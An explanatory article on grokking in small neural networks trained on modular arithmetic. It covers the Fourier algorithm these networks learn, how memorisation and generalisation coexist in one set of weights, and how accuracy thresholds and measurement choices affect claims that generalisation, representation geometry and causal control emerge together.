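# Grokking: whether generalisation, representation geometry and causal control emerge together

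## Grokking and how a small network learns modular addition

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data early but keeps failing on unseen data through a long stretch of further training. It then comes to answer the unseen cases almost perfectly, although the data and training procedure haven't changed. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI first reported this pattern, in small networks, in *Grokking*. They took the word from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*.

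A network's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on held-out data (the test set) normally rise more or less together. In grokking, training accuracy stays near 100% and test accuracy stays low for thousands of steps while the weights keep changing, and then test accuracy jumps. Researchers have asked what happens inside the network during those steps, and whether the jump coincides with two other changes: the network's encoding of its inputs develops a regular geometric structure, and interventions on parts of the network start to change the output as a theory of the network predicts. Checking this requires a task for which people know what the trained network computes, and the best-understood one is modular addition.

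### The standard experiment

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, as on a clock with p hours. For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on a random part of the table of results for operations like this, then tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 4 follows 3. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to reach a similar level.

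Most later work follows a simpler version from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs (about 3,830) as training data. Every update used all the training pairs, so each step is also one epoch, or full pass through the training data.

The memorisation step is the first training step at which training accuracy reaches a set level, usually 99%. The grokking onset is the first step at which test accuracy reaches a set level, usually 95%. The plateau is the period between the memorisation step and the rise in test accuracy.

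These dates vary widely, even under fixed settings. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 transformers on addition modulo 97 that differed only in their random seed. All 30 memorised the training data within 250 steps, and 29 grokked, with onset between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, used a wider transformer with less training data, and every stage came later. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) kept the settings of Nanda and colleagues but replaced addition with multiplication. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed, so this is a smaller change than it looks.

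| Source | Task | Training share | Memorisation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | division mod 97 | 50% | under 1,000 | close to 1,000,000 |
| Nanda and colleagues | addition mod 113 | 30% | by about 1,400 | around 10,000 |
| Mehendale and Chopra | addition mod 97 | 30% | within 250 | 6,500 to 21,000 |
| Manir and Rupa | addition mod 97 | 20% | 2,000 to 4,000 | 32,000 to 80,000 |
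| *The Discrete-Log Clock* | multiplication mod 113 | 30% | about 500 | 9,000 to 14,000 |

The rows use different criteria. For instance, Mehendale and Chopra date generalisation from when test accuracy reaches 95%, and Manir and Rupa from when it reaches 99%. Twofold differences between rows therefore mean little, but the gap between the last two columns is large in every row.

The delay also occurs only when training data is limited. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% did not grok within 40,000 epochs. On a different task, a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near a training share of 25 to 30%, each percentage point less data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

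### The parts of the network

The transformer receives three symbols, a, b and "=", and gives its answer at the position of "=". The embedding matrix, W_E, turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of "=". Each head computes how much weight to put on each position and copies over a weighted mixture of the information at those positions.

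The result goes to the MLP block, which has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, with weights from a matrix W_in, and applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A matrix W_out maps the neurons' outputs back to a 128-number vector, and the unembedding, W_U, turns that vector into 113 scores called logits, one per possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit, and the margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong one. Training lowers a loss that depends on how far the correct logit is above the others, so the loss can keep falling long after accuracy has reached 100%.

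Another path skips the MLP block. Nanda and colleagues found that removing this path left accuracy unchanged, so the logits are approximately the neuron activations multiplied by a single matrix, W_U times W_out.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the standard set-up the fraction is 0.1%, so a weight that gets no gradient from the loss halves in about 700 steps. A matrix's singular directions are a set of perpendicular input directions and a matching set of perpendicular output directions. The matrix stretches each input direction by its own factor (the singular value) and sends it to the matching output direction. Keeping only the k most-stretched directions gives the closest approximation to the matrix that uses k directions, so counting singular directions is a natural way to measure how much of a matrix a network needs.

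Grokking does not require weight decay in general, but weight decay matters a lot in the standard transformer. The one-layer transformers of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without it or a substitute such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. When Mehendale and Chopra trained transformers with weight decay at 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 1.0, the networks memorised but had not generalised when training stopped at step 25,000. However, the million-step run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler network, with one hidden layer, no attention and a squared-error loss, and it grokked at about step 12,700 with weight decay at zero and step 13,400 with weight decay at 0.1.

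### The Fourier solution

Nanda and colleagues took a fully trained network apart and found that it adds numbers by adding angles.

The embedding encodes each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p. The coordinates of that point are cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). The whole number k is the frequency: it sets how many times the points wind round the circle as a runs from 0 to p − 1. Write w for 2πk/p. Attention and the MLP block then combine the waves for a and b into products, which give the angle of the sum through the school identities

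cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The remainder takes care of itself, since a full turn of the circle leads back to the start. Finally, the map from neurons to logits computes, for every candidate answer c,

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

which equals 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network does this for a few frequencies and adds the results, so the score for c is proportional to the sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) over those k.

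Products are hard for a network to compute because it mostly adds. Squaring a sum gives a product, because (u + v)² contains the term 2uv. Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network computes products this way, using a square as its activation function. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the |x|/2 part behaves like a square in that it treats x and −x alike. Attention can also form products, because a head multiplies the content it copies by its position weights, which vary as waves in a and b.

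Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the correct answer is 1. With k = 1, the number 3 sits at the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 at (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give 0.62 for the cosine of the sum and 0.78 for its sine, which is exactly where the number 1 sits. The scores are then:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
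| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone the answer is right, but its margin over the neighbours 0 and 2 is only about 0.38. Adding k = 2 raises the margin to about 1.60. Some of that increase comes from adding a second wave, but even with both waves at half height the margin would be 0.80. The two frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so each lowers the total score of the wrong answers that score highly on the other.

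Combining frequencies becomes necessary at larger p. For any prime p, any one frequency on its own gives the same margin between the correct answer and the closest wrong ones, 1 − cos(2π/p), because changing k only changes which wrong answers come closest. That margin is 0.38 for p = 7 and about 0.0015 for p = 113. In an example Nanda and colleagues give from their own network, an answer eight places off scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost level with the correct one, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

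Their main network used five of 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Networks trained with four other random seeds each used a different set of three or four frequencies. The main network fits the formula closely. Terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, and a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activity for 433 of the 512 neurons.

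### How single-frequency neurons combine

A neuron that squares a sum produces the product the algorithm needs, but it also produces extra terms, and it is not obvious why these don't change the answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using a two-layer network without attention, with 512 neurons and p = 23, trained mostly on the complete table.

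In that network each neuron's input weights follow one cosine wave, cos(wx + φ), where the phase φ is the wave's sideways shift. Its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with exactly twice the phase, 2φ. If the activation is a square, the neuron's contribution to the logit of answer c is proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)]

The wanted score, cos(w(a+b−c)), does not contain the phase φ, but the rest of the bracket does. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so when the output layer adds their contributions, the terms with φ cancel and the wanted scores accumulate. He et al. call this majority voting.

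The factor in front of the bracket does not cancel, and expanding the product gives two extra waves, which peak at c = 2a and c = 2b. With all frequencies present, the total is what He and colleagues call a "flawed indicator". It has a spike at the correct answer, two false spikes half as high above the floor, and a flat floor everywhere else. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the false spikes fall on 6 and 3. If each wanted wave has height 1, the correct answer scores 2.5, the false spikes 0.75 and every other answer −1. The network therefore answers correctly, and training only has to scale up the weights until the lead is decisive.

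He and colleagues also measured how adding frequencies affects the loss. They built 128-neuron networks by hand, kept the overall scale fixed, and varied how many frequencies the neurons covered. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, and practically zero with all 11.

He and colleagues attribute each neuron's single frequency to differences in how fast frequencies grow during training. At random initialisation, every neuron contains a little of each frequency. Early in training, the frequencies do not affect one another, and each grows faster the stronger it already is and the closer its output phase is to double its input phase. A frequency with a small initial advantage therefore soon becomes much stronger than the rest. He and colleagues proved this for squaring activations and small initial weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations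 for Group Composition* (2026), by the same team, extends the single-frequency result to the composition tables of all finite groups, again with a squaring activation and the complete table as training data.

However, Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a lone ReLU neuron has a positive probability of never settling on one frequency. It can become permanently inactive or stay active for only one pair of inputs. The wide network studied by He and colleagues also differs from the transformers studied by Nanda and colleagues. It covers all 11 of its frequencies, whereas the transformers keep three to five out of 56. The cancellation argument carries over to the transformers more easily than the claim that every frequency takes part.

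### Memorising and generalising in one network

Memana's neuron that responds to one pair is the simplest case of memorisation. If it is active only for the pair (3, 5) and raises the logit of 1, it gets that pair right and contributes nothing for any other. Its weights form a spike, so its variation is spread equally across all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, whereas the Fourier solution concentrates nearly all of its variation in a few.

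A network with 512 neurons has too few to use a separate one for each of 3,830 training pairs, so in practice a memorising solution must use the same neurons for multiple pairs. Nanda and colleagues still expect this solution to be spread across frequencies. They also speculate that its complexity grows with the number of training pairs, while the Fourier solution's complexity stays constant.

The same weights can hold both solutions because their logits add. On a training pair, the memorising part and the Fourier part both raise the score of the correct answer. On an unseen pair, the memorising part adds something close to noise. Suppose that (3, 5) is unseen and the noise adds 0.5 to the score of answer 2. If the Fourier part uses only k = 1, answer 2 scores 1.12 and beats the correct answer, which scores 1.00. If it uses both frequencies, the correct answer wins by 2.00 to 0.90. A working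 but weak Fourier part can therefore be present without raising test accuracy much. Accuracy rises once the Fourier margin exceeds the noise, which can happen because the Fourier part grows or the memorising part shrinks.

The separation is less clean in practice. He and colleagues also trained a network that groks, using 75% of the pairs for training and a weight decay of 2.0. By the end of memorisation, around step 2,200, its neurons already leaned towards single frequencies, with noise in the others, a pattern they call a "perturbed Fourier solution". Some of the final structure was therefore in place while the network was still only memorising. Test accuracy at that point was about 70% because the network got the mirror images of its training pairs right. It adds its two inputs together before doing anything else, so it cannot distinguish (a, b) from (b, a). It failed completely on pairs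 it had not seen in either order, so the 70% did not reflect partial generalisation.

Researchers can measure the Fourier part separately because it occupies a few known frequencies. They compute the restricted loss after deleting everything else from the logits, and the excluded loss after deleting only those frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' partly trained network performed better when they kept only the five key frequencies in its logits than when they left the logits unchanged.

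## The claim that three changes happen together, and how each is dated

Researchers often treat the jump in test accuracy as the moment when the network's general solution appears. Manir and Rupa, for example, summarise earlier work as showing that grokking "coincides with the emergence of structured representations", such as the Fourier structure in modular addition. The stronger co-emergence claim is that test accuracy, geometric structure and causal control arise together during grokking. Causal control here means the degree to which intervening on a component of the network, such as an attention head or a group of neurons, changes the output in the way predicted by a stated account of how the network works.

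The claim needs four premises:

1. Each change has a date, meaning a training step, or a narrow range of steps, at which it happens.
2. The three dates coincide.
3. The coincidence is not built into the measures.
4. The dates coincide because the changes have a common cause, or because they are one change measured in three ways.

A change that builds up evenly over a whole training run can be dated only by the step at which it passes a threshold the researcher chose. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that changes in behaviour and changes inside a network need not be simultaneous or equally abrupt, and they give grokking as an example. They also describe controlled experiments in which a sharp jump came from the combined contributions of many attention heads, each of which changed gradually,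 so no single head had a transition to date.

The choice of measure can also make the changes appear to happen together. If a researcher scores causal control by deleting a component and measuring the drop in test accuracy, a network with 2% test accuracy can't lose more than 2 percentage points. The score stays low until test accuracy rises, even if the component has been having the same effect on the training pairs for thousands of steps. Scoring the change in the logits avoids this. Measures of geometric structure have a related weakness, because researchers usually study the finished network first and then look for its features at earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the network). A score for similarity to the finished network reaches its maximum at the end of training, whatever happens earlier.

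### Four meanings of "together"

| Version | Evidence it needs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The changes happen at the same step | Checkpoints closer together than the gap in dispute, and agreement under several reasonable thresholds | A gap in the same direction under all of them |
| They happen in a fixed order | The same order in nearly every random seed, and no early change in networks that never generalise | Reversals, or the early change in networks that never generalise |
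| Their dates vary together across seeds | Under identical settings, networks that are late in one change are late in the other | A correlation near zero between precisely measured dates |
| One change causes another | An experiment that alters the first change during training, leaves the rest alone and thereby moves the second | The first change moves and the second doesn't |

Few experiments have checkpoints close enough together to test whether the three changes happen at the same step. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) compares representation geometry and the causal effect of attention heads at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Two changes 50,000 steps apart could both fall between the last two checkpoints and look simultaneous.

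A fixed order is easier to establish, but coming before generalisation does not by itself show that a signal is connected to the general solution. Memorisation, for example, comes before grokking. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the curvature of the loss around the path of training consistently rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation, but it also grew 30- to 50-fold on operations that the networks never learned to generalise.

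Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, tested order and covariation on the same networks. The synchronisation score was based on the share of neurons in one layer that had the same strongest frequency, or the counterpart of a frequency in tasks other than modular arithmetic. A network counted as synchronised once its score reached 0.5 and stayed there for 500 steps. On multiplication modulo 59 and 97, 35 of 39 networks synchronised during the plateau, so the order was fairly reliable. But networks that synchronised early were hardly more likely than the others to generalise early. Across nine tasks and 178 runs, the rank correlation between the synchronisation date and the grokking onset was only 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On multiplication modulo 97 alone it was −0.08.

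Noise may explain part of that weakness. On those two multiplication tasks, the grokking onset had a standard deviation of only about 550 to 610 steps across seeds, and Sivasankar saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so small dating errors could obscure a real relation. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that one date determines the other.

Correlations across settings look much stronger but are less informative. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* found a close power-law relation between the curvature signal's lead and the grokking onset across a 300-fold range of learning rates (R² = 0.97). But a lower learning rate slows everything in training, so the dates of almost any two changes would move together. Testing the covariation version of the claim requires runs that differ only in their random seed.

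### Intervening on a network and intervening on its training

In this literature, "causal" describes two kinds of experiment. In the first, a researcher changes a component of a network at a fixed checkpoint and looks at the output. In the second, the researcher changes the loss, the weights or the architecture during training and looks at the network that results. The "causal control" in the co-emergence claim refers to the first kind, but showing that geometric structure causes generalisation requires the second.

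Barez and colleagues illustrate the difference with induction heads, attention heads in language models that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B C", these heads help the model predict C when "A B" appears again. Deleting such a head from a finished model shows that an ability depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not that the model acquired the ability because the head formed. Catherine Olsson and colleagues tested whether the mechanism's formation had that effect by changing the architecture so that the mechanism, which normally needs two layers, could form in one. One-layer models then acquired an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

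Experiments on fixed networks can still help date a change if researchers repeat them at different checkpoints. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning* does this at its four training steps, copying a head's activation from the run on one input into the run on another. The results show when a component starts to affect the output, but not what caused the change.

Experiments on training have a different weakness because they seldom change only one thing. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) intervened at the memorisation step by either freezing the overall size of the weights or switching off weight decay. All three unaltered runs grokked, but none of the six altered runs did. This is good evidence that grokking requires something the interventions blocked. However, both interventions kept the weights large and also kept the weight vector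 from turning more than about 12 degrees, compared with about 47 degrees in the runs that grokked. The experiment can't separate the effects of the weights' size and direction, and it doesn't isolate the effect of geometric structure at all.

Researchers can also test a suspected cause by both suppressing and increasing it. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* describes experiments that suppressed the part of the gradient at right angles to the main direction of weight change. This prevented generalisation on four operations, and stronger suppression had a stronger effect. Artificially increasing the curvature signal had no effect, so the signal is more useful for predicting generalisation than for inducing it.

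The two kinds of claim are easy to mix up. For example, in an earlier version of one paper, Sivasankar called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking, but withdrew the claim after finding that the supporting intervention had never manipulated synchronisation.

### Choosing the step that counts

Test accuracy has an obvious scale, but researchers use different thresholds. Sivasankar uses 95%, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses 98%, and *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) uses 99%. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% at three evaluations in a row, because accuracy can cross the threshold repeatedly at high learning rates.

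The choice between 95% and 99% accuracy as the threshold can greatly change when a run counts as having generalised. Truong and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 29 seeds. All 29 runs reached 95% between steps 2,040 and 4,240. Twenty of them reached 99% by step 4,760, but the other nine took until between step 5,700 and step 46,880, in one case 18.5 times as long as it had taken to reach 95%. In those nine runs, the weights shrank below their eventual size and then slowly grew back, while accuracy hovered around 95 to 98%. An internal change at step 5,000 would therefore come after generalisation in every run under the 95% threshold, but before it in nine runs under the 99% threshold.

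Internal measures have no natural scale, so their thresholds are even more arbitrary. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking* counts its curvature signal as having started when it exceeds both ten times its initial level and an absolute value of 20. A shared threshold can also favour one measure over another. Sivasankar scored the same neurons in two ways in networks trained on multiplication, first with the answers in numerical order and then in the order that turns multiplication into addition. At p = 97, untrained networks could already score up to about 0.24 with the second ordering but only 0.05 with the first. From those levels, reaching the shared threshold of 0.5 took a rise of 0.26 with the second ordering and 0.45 with the first.

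Sivasankar corrected for this by requiring an equal rise above each reading's starting level. The reading in the task's own order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at each prime. In a different task, which combines the symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon, a similar lead disappeared under the same correction because it had come from the fixed threshold.

### Why steady improvement can look sudden

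Accuracy is also a problem because it measures only whether an answer is right, not how close it was. The network is right whenever the correct answer's margin over the best wrong one is above zero. If the margins on unseen pairs are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation 1, test accuracy is the share of margins above zero, which is Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

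Now let m rise at a constant rate from −10 to 10 over 20,000 steps, which is 1 unit every 1,000 steps:

| Step | Mean margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | −3.00 | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | −2.00 | 2.3% |
| 8,720 | −1.28 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 11,640 | 1.64 | 95% |
| 12,330 | 2.33 | 99% |

In this example, accuracy stays below 10% for the first 8,720 steps and then climbs to 95% within another 2,920, about 15% of the run, even though the underlying value never rises faster. Its rise from −3 to −2 adds about 2 percentage points to accuracy, while its rise from −1 to 0 adds 34. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the climb from 10% to 95% would take half as long.

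Suppose the researcher also has a score for geometric structure, and that this score is the mean margin rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researcher dates structure to step 10,000, when the score reaches 0.5. Structure then arrives 1,280 steps after generalisation if generalisation means 10% accuracy, on the same step if it means 50%, and 1,640 steps before it if it means 95%. Raising the structure threshold to 0.6 moves its date to step 12,000, which is after accuracy reaches 95%. The order depends only on the thresholds, because the two curves contain the same information throughout.

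A published lead of a thousand steps could therefore be real or an effect of this kind. One check is to move both thresholds and see whether the order stays the same. Another is to plot a measure without a threshold, such as the test loss. When the correct logit is far behind, the usual classification loss is roughly as large as the deficit, so in this example it would fall in a nearly straight line while accuracy stayed flat.

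Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that grokking has no strict definition and that researchers consider a run more "grokking-like" when the jump is more abrupt. They add that the effect often looks striking because of the choice of metric, and is less remarkable in plots of the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, likewise recommends checking whether the internal mechanism changed when a thresholded metric jumps.

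### Grokking in a linear model

In at least one model, the threshold explanation provably explains grokking in full. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a "student" that learns to imitate a "teacher". In the simplest case, both are lists of weights. The input is a vector of independent, normally distributed numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them. The student trains by gradient descent on the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. It has no hidden layer, so it cannot learn new features.

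Write D for the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's. The error on an input is the product of D and x, so across new inputs the errors follow a normal distribution whose variance equals the test loss L. Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a small number ε. This makes accuracy an exact function of the loss:

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf is the error function. Accuracy reaches about 95% when L falls to ε/4. In their main experiments ε is 0.001 and the loss starts near 1, which gives an accuracy of 2.5%. Each tenfold fall in the loss then takes accuracy to 8%, 25%, 68% and 99.8%.

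The delay between training and test accuracy comes from the limited training data. A finite sample of inputs varies more in some directions than in others, and gradient descent corrects D fastest along the directions with the most variation. After a while, most of the remaining error is in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, so it adds little to the training loss but counts in full toward the loss on new inputs. Late in training, the test loss exceeds the training loss by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)², where λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. This factor is about 12 for λ = 0.5 and about 380 for λ = 0.9. Both losses fall smoothly, but the training loss gets below ε/4 first.

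For very small ε, the delay is approximately

log(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 this gives about 41 steps when there are ten examples per input dimension and about 720 when there are two. As λ approaches 1 the delay grows without limit. Above 1 there are fewer examples than dimensions, so without weight decay some directions never get corrected and the student never generalises perfectly.

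Because the threshold ε plays no part in training, Levi and colleagues call grokking in this setting "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" and see no change from memorisation to understanding. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), written at the same time, also reports grokking in linear models, and in Gaussian processes, which predict from similarities between examples. Adding irrelevant input dimensions lengthened the delay in its experiments, which fits the role of λ. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) extends the linear case to ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

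A long delay followed by a steep rise in test accuracy cannot show, on its own, that a network has acquired structured representations, because the linear student produces the same curve without any. These models are less informative about modular addition. Levi and colleagues note that accuracy is an explicit function of the loss in their set-up, which is convenient but not usually the case. Their linear model also predicts that test loss falls steadily during the plateau, but in the standard transformer it stays high and then drops sharply, much as accuracy stays low and then jumps.

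### When the loss is flat too

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, give the most direct reply to the threshold explanation. They used kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with every training example and adding up the stored examples' contributions. A kernel machine normally has a fixed way of comparing inputs. Mallinar and colleagues let it learn a better one by repeating two steps:

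1. Solve exactly for the predictor that fits all the training data.
2. Measure how sensitive the predictor's outputs are to each part of the input, average this over the training data, and use the resulting "feature matrix" to reweight the inputs for the next round.

Since the first step is exact, training loss is zero and training accuracy is 100% at every iteration. Only the feature matrix changes from one iteration to the next.

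On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight iterations and then rose sharply to 100%. The test loss, an average over 61 outputs, was also flat for those eight iterations. Averaging might have hidden steady progress on the correct output, but Mallinar and colleagues found the same plateau in the loss on that output alone. A continuous measure of performance can therefore plateau too. A small threshold effect remains, since in a run modulo 59 the test loss started to improve around iteration 10 and accuracy followed a few iterations later.

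The feature matrix, by contrast, improved from the start. In the trained machine, the block that links the first number to the second is circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted by one place, wrapping round at the end. Each entry depends only on the difference between the two numbers modulo p or, in a mirrored form, on their sum. Such matrices act on each Fourier frequency separately, which connects them to the Fourier solution. Mallinar and colleagues found that the block's distance from this pattern shrank almost linearly over the first ten iterations. The feature matrix also grew steadily more similar to its final form.

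They then supplied the structure directly by transforming the inputs with random circulant matrices, and trained an ordinary kernel machine with no feature learning. It generalised better than the machines that had to learn their features. Neural networks with one hidden layer, trained on 17.5% of the pairs, reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 epochs on the ordinary ones. Because this experiment intervened on training, it supports the causal claim that the right features are enough to remove most of the delay. The timing alone could not support that claim.

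The two results are compatible. In the linear model the features are fixed and the loss improves smoothly, so the jump comes from the accuracy threshold, whereas in the kernel machine the features improve smoothly and the loss jumps. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) helps interpret the second case by separating a network into an encoder, which produces the representation, and a readout, the final layer that turns it into logits. On modular addition and two other tasks, the representation improved gradually before the grokking onset, while the readout stayed biased towards the training data. Accuracy and loss are measured on the readout's output, so they may not reflect that progress. The kernel machine is an extreme case, since it fits the training data perfectly at every iteration however poor its features are.

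The kernel result is evidence against the claim that the three changes happen at the same step, at least for geometric structure. It also casts doubt on the premise that each change has a date. If structure improves almost linearly from the first iteration, the step at which it "appears" depends on the threshold, much as in the margin example. The flat test loss shows only that performance has something like a date.

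Mallinar and colleagues present their findings as evidence against the view that sudden abilities are generally a "mirage" created by discontinuous metrics, which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had argued about large language models. They concede one case in which the metric did matter. When they varied the amount of training data instead of the number of iterations, test accuracy rose fairly sharply once about 25% of the data was used for training, but test loss improved gradually. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Krakauer and colleagues doubt that such curves can settle the matter. In their view, calling an ability emergent requires identifying a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour, whether the curve is smooth or abrupt.

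Finding that mechanism early is difficult because the measures that revealed the kernel machine's hidden progress depend on knowing the finished solution. For multiplication, even the final feature matrix shows no visible pattern inside its blocks until one reorders the numbers as successive powers of a suitable base, which turns multiplication into addition. A researcher who didn't know to reorder them could look at a fully organised matrix and conclude that its structure had never formed.

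## When Fourier structure becomes visible

Each measure of geometric structure detects one kind of pattern, so when structure appears depends on the measure used. In networks trained on modular arithmetic, researchers have measured periodic patterns in the weights, clusters of inputs that share an answer, and loops in the arrangement of the numbers. They report structure appearing as early as before the network memorises its training data and as late as about 1,000 steps after it generalises.

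### Measuring waves in the weights

Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed an early measure, the representation quality index, in 2022. If a network has arranged its numbers evenly along a line, then E(a) + E(b) = E(c) + E(d) whenever a + b = c + d, where E(a) is the embedding vector for a. The index is the share of such equations that hold within a small tolerance. It suits ordinary addition better than modular addition, because when the numbers are arranged on a circle, the two vector sums lie along the same line but usually differ in length. With p = 7 and one frequency, E(0) + E(3) has length 0.45 and E(1) + E(2) has length 1.80, although both pairs add up to 3.

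Fourier measures avoid this problem. The simplest splits the embedding into waves, adds up the power (the squared height) at each frequency, and reports the share in the strongest few. Manir and Rupa use the top five frequencies, and *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) uses the top eight. If the power were spread evenly over the 48 frequencies available at p = 97, any five would hold 10% and any eight 17%. Manir and Rupa found concentrated embeddings after grokking in transformers and in simpler networks without attention. However, their transformer's five strongest frequencies included 0, a constant rather than a wave, so a high share can include power that plays no part in the Fourier solution.

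The share also describes the embedding as a whole and doesn't show whether individual units specialise. The Fourier inverse participation ratio (IPR) does:

IPR = (1/N) Σₖ Σ_f ŵₖ(f)⁴

Here N is the number of units, f runs from 0 to p − 1, and ŵₖ(f) is the size of frequency f in the weights of unit k, scaled so that each unit's squared sizes add up to 1. A cosine wave appears at both f and p − f, with half its power at each. A unit with a single frequency therefore scores (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, and a unit that divides its power equally among n frequencies scores 1/(2n). Unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03.

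### Waves in networks that never generalise

Periodic structure often appears early. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained a network on addition modulo 53 and tabulated the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of numbers. Diagonal bands in this table mean that similarity depends on the difference between the two numbers, as it would if the numbers were evenly spaced around a circle. The bands were faintly visible at epoch 300, when training accuracy peaked, and clearer at epoch 450, when test accuracy began to rise.

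Mehendale and Chopra tested whether an early rise of this kind is specific to networks that go on to grok. They recorded the IPR over an initial stretch of training, then noted the first step at which it rose more than three standard deviations above that baseline. With a 5,000-step baseline, all 14 grokking transformers crossed the threshold before the onset, by a median of 5,250 steps. But all seven transformers that memorised without generalising also crossed it, as did all five simpler networks trained on randomly permuted labels, which had no rule to learn.

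The length of the lead was also partly an artefact. In the simpler network, the IPR crossed the threshold at the first recorded step after the baseline in nearly every run, whether the baseline lasted 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 steps. A longer baseline therefore produced a shorter lead. Measures of matrix rank did not have this problem, but they mostly changed after the onset, too late to serve as warnings. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, baseline and threshold on this network. Only one, which used the size of the gradient, detected every onset early without a false alarm, and this could be luck given how many combinations they tried.

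Given this result, a rise in the IPR is not evidence that a network is about to generalise. The result doesn't show that the networks that never generalised became as periodic as the others, because if the baseline hardly varies, a value three standard deviations above it can still be far below 1/2.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found much more complete structure in networks that failed to generalise. These networks had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and trained on addition modulo 97, with up to 30% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. With 30% wrong labels, they got only 0.40% of unseen pairs right. Yet in their most periodic neurons, the weights for both inputs and the output had the same frequency, and the output phase was the sum of the two input phases, as the Fourier solution requires.

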